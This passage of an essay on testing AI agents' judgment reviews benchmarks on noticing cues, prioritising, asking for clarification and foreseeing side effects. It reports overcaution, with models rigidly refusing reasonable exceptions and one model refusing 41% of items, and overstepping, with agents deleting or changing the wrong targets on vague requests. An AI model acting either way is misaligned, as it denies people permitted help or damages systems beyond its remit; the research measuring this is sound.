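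Specialised knowledge is another likely cause. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page lists healthcare and finance versions of DAYJOB, which also ask the agent to work out what needs doing. Opus 5.5 passes 48.3% of attempts on the healthcare version, 42.5% on the finance version and 9.2% on the tax version. The tax assignments may need rarer knowledge or have stricter criteria. Either explanation is more likely than the model's judgment being that much worse on tax.

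Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 on the public tasks and found that about three quarters were problems of understanding or approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of knowledge about the field. Agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the specialist software an expert would have chosen. That explanation is plausible, but choosing an approach also takes judgment, and an agent that recognised the gap in its knowledge could have looked for guidance before starting. It is hard to tell from a failed task alone whether the agent lacked knowledge or used poor judgment. In the condo case, the agent's correct answer about the two dates is evidence that it knew the rule. For most failures, a test builder would have to check separately what the agent knew, for example by asking a fresh copy directly about the missing fact.

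## How could a test show whether an agent notices what matters?

When an agent fails to act on an important fact, it may never have come across the fact, may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and done nothing. A test builder can start to separate these failures by writing two versions of a case that differ in one fact and comparing what the agent does in each.

The table applies this idea to the customer complaints, with one pair of versions for each part of noticing.

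| Part of noticing | What differs between the two versions | How the agent's behaviour should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a cue nobody pointed out | A release log shows a billing update an hour before the first complaint, or a day after it | It suspects the update only if the update came first |
| Giving the cue the right meaning | Customers with two charges have one subscription, or two | It looks for a billing fault only if they have one |
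| Noticing that something is absent | The nightly payments report is missing, or arrives as usual | It checks the payments system only if the report is missing |
| Ignoring striking but irrelevant detail | One complaint is in furious capitals, or makes the same point politely | It doesn't |
| Seeking missing information | The refund policy is in the files, or it isn't | It asks about refunds only if it can't find the policy |

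An agent can find useful information and still fail to use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' working environments. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of those runs. An agent might not have used a solution because doing so looked like cheating, so a test of judgment should plant cues that an honest worker would use.

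The right reply often depends on a detail the user mentions in passing. In an example from *ProactBench* (2026), a user asks what belongs in a design review package for a small street project and adds that the coordinator is away. A good reply gives the checklist and points out that nobody may be responsible for the schedule. GPT-5.5 earned partial credit because it noticed the coordination problem but mostly supplied the checklist.

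Absences are harder to detect. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at identifying what someone had removed from a text, possibly because a model can't attend directly to words that aren't there. Newer models may do better. The commander at the plastics factory faced a harder version of this problem, since he had to know that the smoke should have turned white.

### Two versions of one case

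In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a very simple form of the paired design. They asked models whether a humidifier would be a wise choice for a very dry room and for a dangerously wet one, then asked the same about an industrial dehumidifier. All four questions require the same knowledge of the machines, but the right answer changes with the room's humidity.

A model that ignores the room gives the same answer to both questions about a machine, so it gets one right and one wrong. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, that model scores zero, while a model that guesses at random scores 25%.

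Agents also vary from run to run, so one change of action proves little. A test builder can run each version many times and calculate

$$\text{effect of the cue} = P(\text{action} \mid \text{cue present}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{cue absent})$$

This difference should be close to zero for an irrelevant detail. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested one such detail, the way a patient speaks, in 115,200 calls to eight models. It repeated each version three times to measure how much the answers varied by chance. The way the patient spoke didn't alter the diagnoses of leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. This is good evidence that they can ignore style, but a false clue about the illness itself would be harder to ignore.

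### Hits and false alarms

If the agent acts on a cue that is present, it scores a hit. If it takes the same action when the cue is absent, it raises a false alarm. Signal detection theory combines the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ into two measures:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$ or d-prime, measures how well the agent tells the two versions apart. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence it wants before acting, with negative values for agents that act readily. An agent with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has $z(0.8) = 0.84$ and $z(0.2) = -0.84$, so

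$$d' = 0.84 - (-0.84) = 1.68, \qquad c = 0$$

The table compares this agent with three others, assuming 20 cases with the cue and 20 without.

| Agent | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Eager | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Raises every alarm | 100% | 100% | 0 | −1.98 |

Ranking these agents by hits alone would put the agent that always raises an alarm first, although it can't tell the versions apart. The cautious agent would come last, despite having almost the same sensitivity as the balanced agent. Because $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, the last row uses a standard correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors in a checking test,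 so that people can't score well by being suspicious of everything.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents software problems either in full or as summaries that left out important details. When the prompt told them to check carefully that they had all the information they needed, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 each asked questions for 91% of the summaries. But Llama also asked questions for 95% of the complete problems, compared with 24% for Claude. Claude's sensitivity works out at 2.05 and Llama's at −0.30, which is slightly worse than chance. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why a test needs complete requests as well as vague ones.

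Accuracy can also hide whether a model uses a tool too rarely or too often. Dong and colleagues cite two small models with almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, at deciding when to use a tool. One rarely used it, even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

How readily an agent ought to act depends on how common the problem is and what mistakes cost. Signal detection theory gives the threshold as

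$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{no problem})}{P(\text{problem})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

when the costs include the benefits the agent gives up by being wrong. The agent should act when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely with a problem as without one. If one case in ten has a problem and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, $\beta^*$ is 1, which corresponds to $c = 0$.

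Most tests use equal numbers of both versions, which makes false alarms look less troublesome than they would be at work. If only one case in a hundred had a problem, the balanced agent would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones per hundred cases, so about 4% of its alarms would be right. Some researchers use "false-alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are wrong. *PRISM* (2026) reports rates above 50% for assistants that offer unrequested help, and it appears to use this definition, since its false-alarm rates and precision add up to 100%. That share matters to users, but it can't replace $F$ in the formula for $d'$.

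### Ordering tests before naming a disease

In these pairs, the cue is somewhere the agent can find it, but a doctor often has to decide which question or test would produce it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test of this skill. The agent starts with a few sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and a second model, the gatekeeper, reveals a finding only when the agent requests it. Each test adds its estimated price to the total cost of the diagnosis.

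OpenAI's o3 reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases at an average cost of $7,850. When o3 played a panel of five doctors, including one who challenged the leading diagnosis and one who looked for cheaper tests, it diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400. On the 56 most recent cases, 21 physicians averaged 19.9% correct at an average cost of $2,963. The physicians were generalists who couldn't consult colleagues or search online, so this isn't a fair comparison with normal medical practice.

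One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered what a patient might swallow in hospital, asked about sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The gatekeeper originally answered "Not Available" when the published case didn't include a test. The agent could infer from this that it was looking in the wrong place, so Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper invent plausible results instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A more serious gap is that every patient was ill. The bill discourages needless testing, but the results can't show how often an agent would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

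*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 333 cases written by clinicians, who also listed the questions and actions each case required. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of the patients correctly but met every requirement in only 29.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% and 24.3% on the same measures. Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the required questions on average but completed all the required actions, such as ordering tests, in 44.1% of cases.

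A correct diagnosis can therefore hide an incomplete assessment, but not every omission is a failure to notice something important. For example, an agent loses credit for not asking a question even if the patient has already volunteered the answer. A more informative test would pair two cases that differ in the answer to one question. If that difference changes the correct diagnosis or treatment, an agent that never asks will get one of the cases wrong.

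The number of requests is also a poor measure. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) points out that an agent that requests few tests may be efficient or may have stopped too soon, and one that requests many may be thorough or lost. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) offers a better standard for psychiatric cases. It reveals each case in sections and compares the point where the model commits to a diagnosis with the earliest point where psychiatrists thought there was enough information to make one.

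### Asking about an unclear request

Agents also have to decide whether to ask the person who gave them the job for clarification. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 requests to change a computer system, such as deleting old branches of code, and worded each one in 32 ways. The system and the correct action stayed the same. When the request named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and agents changed something they shouldn't have in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted.

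Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and 64.0% when it could have affected a shared or live system. These averages include clear requests, for which acting is right whatever the stakes, so they alone don't show that agents ignored the danger. But agents were no more accurate in choosing a target when the stakes were higher.

The software around a model also affects whether an agent asks a question. With the same OpenAI model, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own coding tool and 10.5% in another tool. Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models, so the exact rates may not apply to today's best agents.

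Some gaps in a task's information appear only once work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 tasks and let agents ask a simulated person questions. Given three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. It resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request.

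To discourage endless questions, Trinh and colleagues combine precision $P$, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps the agent resolves:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An agent that resolved 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. The scoring therefore penalises irrelevant questions. But every task has something missing, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would refrain from asking questions when a request is complete.

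More recent models still benefit greatly from asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them without contacting the simulated client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra did best among the nine models that asked questions, completing 67%. But the instructions told agents to clarify important details, so these scores measure how well they asked, not whether they would have realised they needed to.

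### When the question gives the cue away

If a test asks an agent whether anything is wrong, the agent learns that something might be. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) showed how much this matters with 64 invented radiology reports, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung. Four models mentioned the other problem in 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, but almost every time when asked for all clinically important findings.

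The second request shows that the models could recognise the danger, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their silence. Shin also told them to report only the nodule, and they all did, but this tests whether they follow instructions more than whether they notice what matters.

More specific prompts can raise the hit rate while making judgment worse. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested a model as a checker of written reasoning. When asked whether the reasoning contained any factual or logical error, the model caught 31% of the omissions. A prompt describing types of error raised this hit rate to 79% without increasing false alarms. Telling the model to look for missing premises raised the hit rate to 90%, but false alarms rose from 20% to 50%, so $d'$ fell from about 1.65 to 1.28.

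A test can therefore collect several kinds of evidence, from the least leading to the most.

| Evidence | Example from the complaints case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted action | The agent investigates the billing update | If it doesn't, it may not have seen the log |
| Neutral probe | "Write a handover note for a colleague" | The agent may first make the connection while writing |
| Open question | "Did you notice anything unusual?" | The question suggests there was something to notice |
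| Direct question | "Could the billing update have caused this?" | The question supplies the cue |

In *Beyond the Task*, Rahman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar sequence with agents controlling a simulated home robot. During 24 household requests, the robot might pass a puddle spreading towards a power strip, or an arrow on the floor that usually pointed to the room with the requested item. Nobody mentioned these patterns. In matched versions of each house, the puddle stayed the same size and the arrow pointed at random. The researchers also logged what the camera could see, so they could tell whether the agent had ignored a pattern or the pattern had never come into view.

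The researchers tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Three of the four went straight to the right room 14 to 26 percentage points more often when the shortcut worked, but none told the owner about it. Across 60 runs with a growing hazard, the agents warned the owner once. Yet every agent recognised that the hazard was growing when the researchers showed it the development outside the task. Asking agents to report any patterns made them all notice more, but they also reported patterns that didn't exist.

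An evaluator would have concluded from direct questions that these agents could spot a hazard, but from counting their warnings that they almost never did. Unprompted action is the better measure of how an agent will behave at work, and asking questions afterwards helps explain a failure. These questions should go to separate copies of the agent, as in Li and colleagues' test. Each copy should also be compared with one from the version without the cue, because an agent that blames the billing update in both versions hasn't recognised the cue.

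## How could a test show whether an agent puts first things first?

An agent investigating the customer complaints may find several problems at once and not be able to fix them all. Prioritisation means ordering work, and dropping some of it, when time, money or attention runs short and goals conflict. A checklist of completed items is mostly a poor measure of this skill. An agent that stops a faulty billing run at nine in the morning gets the same mark as one that stops it at five in the afternoon, after hundreds more customers have paid twice. An agent that was right to leave something undone also loses marks.

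### What delay costs

Time-decay scoring makes each job lose value until the agent finishes it. Suppose the agent has three jobs.

| Job | Time needed | Value at the start | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the faulty billing | 1 hour | 100 | 20 |
| Reply to a large customer who is threatening to leave | 1 hour | 60 | 10 |
| Write the weekly report | 3 hours | 60 | 0 |

If job $i$ starts with value $v_i$, loses $r_i$ an hour and is finished at hour $t_i$, the total is

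$$V = \sum_i \max(0,\; v_i - r_i t_i)$$

An agent that follows the order in the table finishes the jobs at hours 1, 2 and 5 and earns 80 + 40 + 60 = 180. An agent that works in the reverse order finishes them at hours 3, 4 and 5 and earns 60 + 20 + 0 = 80. Both agents would score three out of three on a checklist of finished jobs.

The best order follows from comparing neighbouring jobs. If job $i$ takes $d_i$ hours and goes first, it costs job $j$ a total of $r_j d_i$. If job $j$ goes first, it costs job $i$ a total of $r_i d_j$. So as long as neither job has lost all its value, job $i$ should go first when

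$$\frac{r_i}{d_i} > \frac{r_j}{d_j}$$

The starting values don't affect the best order, so even a very valuable job can wait if delay doesn't reduce its value. They do matter when the agent can't finish everything. With four hours instead of five, billing and the report are worth 140 together, while billing and the reply are worth 120, so the agent should drop the reply even though it came second in the full plan. An evaluator can set the same jobs under both time limits and see whether the agent's plan changes.

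Raw totals flatter poor planners. The six possible orders average 130, so an agent that picked one at random would expect 72% of the best total. A fairer score subtracts that average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

The best order then scores 1, random ordering averages 0, and the worst order here scores −1.

The agent shouldn't see the table, because it has to work out for itself that double charges are piling up and that nobody will read the report before Friday. The test author has to choose the numbers, and a reasonable person might choose others, so a good scenario has a best order that stays the same across reasonable choices. In this one, billing should come before the reply as long as billing loses value faster, whether the rates are 20 and 10 or 12 and 11.

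### The in-basket exercise

Employers use a similar problem, the in-basket exercise, to select managers. Candidates receive documents that might be in a manager's inbox and write down what they would do about each one. The test writers first analyse the job, then write and try out the items and rating scales.

*In-baskets* (Whetzel and Rotenberry, 2012) gives an example in which the candidate plays a newly promoted human resources manager. In item 3, managers have complained about recent recruits, so the head of staff selection wants to develop a new test for programmers and hire a psychologist to help. Item 8 is a voicemail from Pat, an administrative assistant, who suggests lunch and mentions having just finished a master's degree in labour relations. In item 13, the head of labour relations is short of experienced staff before a difficult union negotiation and plans to hire from outside.

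The useful fact about Pat is in the message that looks least important. A candidate who misses the connection and approves the first request without question gets a low mark for managing resources. A candidate gets a high mark for finding out whether selection really caused the complaints, and for suggesting Pat to the head of labour relations while leaving room to hire from outside if Pat isn't experienced enough.

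Evidence that the in-basket exercise predicts job performance is weak. Whetzel and Rotenberry combined 32 studies of 3,986 people and found a correlation of 0.18 between in-basket scores and job performance, so the scores account for about 3% of the variation in performance. The correlation rises to 0.36 after they correct for unreliable measures of performance, but doubling the result means assuming those measures were very unreliable. The correlation was 0.20 in studies that tested current employees but only 0.11 in studies that tested applicants and measured their performance later, perhaps because the people scoring current employees sometimes knew how well they did their jobs.

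Whetzel and Rotenberry also expected rating scales, which need human judgment, to predict performance better than checklists of actions. The correlation with performance was 0.18 for rating scales and 0.15 for checklists, and both fell to 0.12 after an adjustment for studies that were probably missing because their results were weak. Richer scoring may be worth the extra effort when testing an agent, but a test builder would have to show this.

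The inbox test needs some changes for an agent. Managers feel pressed partly because reading takes time, but a language model can read forty messages in seconds. The test should therefore limit the agent's actions, for example to a total of fifteen replies, calls or requests for a colleague's time. The limit also has to count decisions, or the agent could put ten of them in one email. The evaluator can then run the same inbox with a limit of eight and see what the agent drops, or bring one deadline forward and see whether the agent gives that item higher priority.

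### When a rule defeats its purpose

Sometimes an instruction conflicts with the reason someone gave it. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) tested 303 people in the United States and 13 models on ten scenarios of this kind. Each scenario had a rule and six versions of a case that broke it. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake asks you to pay no more than $10, but the shop charges between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version.

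When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it, but models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-4o's explanation was that overspending by a cent might upset the friend. In another scenario, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, but the customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. Most people (72.7%) accepted the return, while models usually refused.

People also adjusted to the size of the exception. 90.6% refused to deliver to a customer 15 miles outside the delivery area, but 59.6% agreed when the customer was only 0.01 miles outside. Most models refused at nearly the same rate whatever the distance. Only the larger exceptions, such as the $25 flour, would reveal the opposite fault of always making an exception.

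Telling models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, helped much more. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each model's refusal rate and people's.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Trained on yes-or-no answers | Trained on explanations | Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
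| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 explanations than from 303 bare answers. DiSorbo and colleagues say explanations are critical, but Gemini did slightly better with yes-or-no answers, so the claim holds for only one of the two models. Their results on other scenarios are more persuasive. They checked whether the models had only learned to refuse less often and concluded that this wasn't the case.

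Agreeing with the majority isn't always good judgment, though. When a family earned one dollar too much to qualify for welfare, 79.1% of people approved the benefits anyway, which a real caseworker may have no authority to do. The yes-or-no format also ruled out messaging the friend about the expensive flour, which is the obvious response. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models, but the design would work just as well today.

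### Patients who get worse while the model thinks

In the earlier scenarios, the agent can take as long as it likes, but some tests add time pressure. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in charge of simulated patients in a program for training doctors. Each case lasts up to 20 minutes, test results take time to arrive, and the patient can deteriorate while the model is deciding. The model attempted each of four cases 60 times, and the researchers compared it with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and one attempt per case by an emergency physician.

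On the three emergency-room cases, the agent stabilised the patient in 95.0% of attempts, and the students did so in 89.3%. The students had mostly attempted the easiest case, and adjusting for this widens the gap to about 20 percentage points. The agent was also faster, averaging 303 seconds compared with the students' 484.

One patient arrived with fever, chest pain and low oxygen. The agent usually checked his vital signs, gave him oxygen and began other treatment before speaking to him, while the physician spoke to him first. The agent stabilised him in 88.3% of attempts but chose the right diagnosis, pneumonia, in only 55%, compared with 94% for the students. It recognised the pneumonia but often chose sepsis as the main diagnosis. A test that scored only the final diagnosis would not have shown that the agent usually gave urgent treatment in time.

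Across the three cases, the agent took 22% of the recommended steps for talking to the patient, while students took 62%. Giving oxygen before asking questions is defensible when someone can't breathe properly, but the agent may also have undervalued what patients could tell it. We can't tell which explanation is right from these cases, because a user can complete them without most of the conversation. A test with two matched patients, only one allergic to the usual antibiotic, would give a clearer answer.

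The agent also spent more on tests, at $660 per case against the physician's $346 on the two cases the physician completed. The difference in speed is less informative because the agent could press any button by naming it, while the physician lost time to unfamiliar menus and ran out of time on the third case.

No single sequence was correct. The agent's attempts at a case shared most of their actions, but only 3% to 8% began with the most common ten steps in the same order. A grader who compared each attempt with one expert's sequence would have marked down many successful ones. A test can avoid this by letting the patient's condition respond to delay, because any order that works in time then gets credit.

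### Spending a fixed research budget

The scarce resource can also be computing power. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and 40 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the score. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

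The main score is a ratio, measured at a result that both the expert and the model reached:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed}}{\text{chip hours the model needed}}$$

If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a wide 95% confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37) because the multiplier varied widely between problems. The comparison favoured the humans in one respect, since it compared the experts' best attempt with the model's average over six attempts.

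The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months. Their ability to reach a good result with little computing power has therefore improved faster than the results themselves. A test that measured only final results would have missed most of this progress.

Experts were still better at some parts of the work. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who did best began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway, so it could keep using its budget on one that wasn't working.

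TasteVal gives the agent a clear measure of progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems were too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the experts it was compared with had the scoring method, so 0.54 probably understates the model's relative ability. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that uses its resources well towards a clear goal will do as well when it has to define the goal itself.

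The problems were also chosen in advance. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, tests the earlier choice of what to study by having a model judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Nobody has carried out both projects to see which was worth more, so the score is based on experts' preferences.

### When trained people disagree about who comes first

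A medic with two wounded patients and time to treat only one may face a choice on which equally competent colleagues disagree. In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme to build and test AI for such decisions. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), argues that the usual tests can't work here because they need an agreed right answer. It proposes testing whether the system decides as a trusted person would, with the eventual aim of letting it decide without a human involved.

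Researchers first give people difficult choices and use the answers to estimate attributes such as how willing each person is to take risks. They then give the system the same kind of choices and calculate an alignment score, notionally from 0 to 1, for how closely its attributes match those of a chosen person or group.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of such a test, with 62 triage scenarios and six attributes. The attributes include protocol focus, a tendency to follow the rules even when an exception seems justified, and moral desert, a tendency to favour patients who behaved well or weren't to blame for their injuries. Each possible answer is labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute, and the model scores a point when its answer has the label the researchers asked for.

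*ALIGN* (2025), which presents a tool for this kind of matching, includes a scenario in which a thief has the most serious injuries. A model with no target attribute treated the thief first because of those injuries. A system matched to someone with high moral desert would be expected to treat another patient first, and the test would count that as correct.

Without instructions, Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, matched the target about half the time. When the researchers described the attribute and took a vote over repeated answers, it matched high targets 83.0% of the time and low targets 86.4%. They could therefore steer the model. But they had designed the labels to be obvious to people, so the results don't show that the model could infer a commander's priorities from messier evidence.

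Later work tested whether people want such a system. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, using four attributes that included how far people favour their own unit and how much they protect themselves. Participants trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22. When they had to delegate to either a matched system or an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. They couldn't keep the decision themselves, so the 85% doesn't show how often they would choose to delegate.

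DARPA originally planned to move from small-unit triage to mass casualties, but the second phase has turned to cybersecurity. That phase began in April 2025, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that the new goal is to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60% to 85%.

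The case for matching is reasonable. If trained people disagree because they value different things, a single answer key imposes one set of values and hides the disagreement. A hospital commander who will answer for the system's decisions also has a legitimate interest in how it weighs risks. It is better to set those priorities openly and change them when the mission changes than to keep the ones a developer fixed years earlier.

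But an agent that matches someone's priorities may still have bad ones. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another, so a system that copied a commander's preference for their own unit could break the law. Measuring success by trust makes this problem worse, because people may trust a system for sharing their faults.

Shared values are also not enough for safe delegation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that someone who shares an agent's values should be willing to delegate every decision to it only if they also totally trust its beliefs. A system with the commander's exact priorities will still treat the wrong patient first if it misreads a wound. Some disagreements between trained people may likewise arise because one of them missed something.

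Matching is therefore better for choosing between acceptable options than for identifying which options are acceptable. A triage test could first fail any choice that is unlawful or based on a misread injury. It could then use the alignment score to describe which of the remaining choices the system tends to make, and the people responsible could decide whether they want that tendency.

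## How could a test show whether an agent foresees trouble and changes its mind?

An agent can put the right problem first and still make things worse. Suppose it stops the double charges by switching off all automatic payments. At midnight, another program finds thousands of unpaid accounts and closes them. An experienced person might have foreseen this by mental simulation, the step in the RPD model where people imagine carrying out a plan. The agent may also be wrong about what caused the double charges, and must then notice that the evidence no longer fits its frame and find a better one. An agent may be good at one of these skills but bad at the other, so a test should score them separately.

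### Forecasting what an action will do

An evaluator can ask the agent how likely it thinks various effects of an action are, let it act, and compare the forecasts with what happens. The Brier score measures how far off they were. If the agent gives effect $i$ a probability $p_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it doesn't, the score over $N$ forecasts is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

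A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the agent plans to undo the billing update. It gives a 90% chance that the double charges will stop within an hour, 80% that new customers will still be able to sign up, and 70% that today's invoices will go out. The first two things happen, but the invoices don't go out:

$$B = \frac{0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.7^2}{3} = 0.18$$

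If an effect has a true probability $q$ and the agent states a probability $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. This is lowest when $p = q$, so exaggerating raises the expected penalty.

The score needs a standard of comparison, because some outcomes are easy to predict. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models how likely they were to complete each of 100 tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, which succeeded about 73% of the time, had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Predicting 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20. Two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, when predicting their own success rates for every task would have scored about 0.25. All three models were overconfident, by 13 to 38 percentage points.

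An agent may correctly expect to fail without knowing what will go wrong, so asking it to predict particular effects tests foresight better. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) showed 20 models the history of a computer system and a final action, and asked them to predict the system's response. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.6% of 1,632 predictions right. On average, models predicted correctly 43.5% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 5.1% of the time when it changed something not named in the action, as when closing an account also cancels a pending refund.

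This suggests that models are bad at predicting side effects, but nearly all the items with such side effects also had long histories to track, which may be part of the difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score of 26.4% is also misleading, because the benchmark counts refusals as failures and the model refused 41% of the items, mostly due to safeguards against cyberattacks. It got about 45% of the rest right, though those may have been easier.

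A test can check the predictions an agent writes in its reasoning while working, because asking for a forecast doesn't show whether the agent would have made one unprompted. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used this method and found that training a model to predict how computer systems respond raised the accuracy of these predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject unknown recipients before looking up where to send their mail, so it changed the recipient settings first. The model without this training predicted the opposite order and ran out of time.

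An evaluator could also give the agent a simulator and check whether the agent uses it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents tended not to use one even when it would have helped, and that larger or more capable models used it less.

### A flaw several steps ahead

The midnight account closures are an example of a flaw that appears only if the agent follows its plan for several steps. The command to switch off payments works, customers stop complaining, and nothing goes wrong until the other program runs, so the agent can't rely on an error message to warn it.

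The test is fair only if the evaluator puts the necessary facts where the agent could reasonably find them. One file might contain the instructions for switching off payments, and another the rule that the midnight program closes any account with a missed payment. In a matched version, the program gives customers seven days to pay, so switching off payments for one night is safe. The evaluator then compares what the agent does in each version before the switch-off, while the agent can still avoid the harm. Adding steps between the action and the harm would test how far ahead the agent looks.

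If the agent misses the flaw, asking a fresh copy about the midnight program can help show whether the agent didn't understand the danger or didn't think the plan through.

### Checking before an irreversible step

An agent needs to check before it takes an action that nobody can undo. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things such as cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Sometimes two reservations matched the name, and the researchers varied how much the search revealed about the second. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking which one the user meant.

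| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search gave a count of two, the three newest models always opened the second record and then held back. They also went ahead almost every time there was only one match, so they weren't just being cautious. We can learn little about judgment from the last row, since nothing the agents saw suggested a second record. A test builder has to make sure a sensible check could reveal the problem.

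Zhao and colleagues also tried telling the earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorised. When the count showed two matches, the share of agents that went ahead fell from 54% to 9%, but most agents also became less likely to act when there was only one match. An evaluator who looked only at the dangerous cases would have mistaken this extra caution for better foresight.

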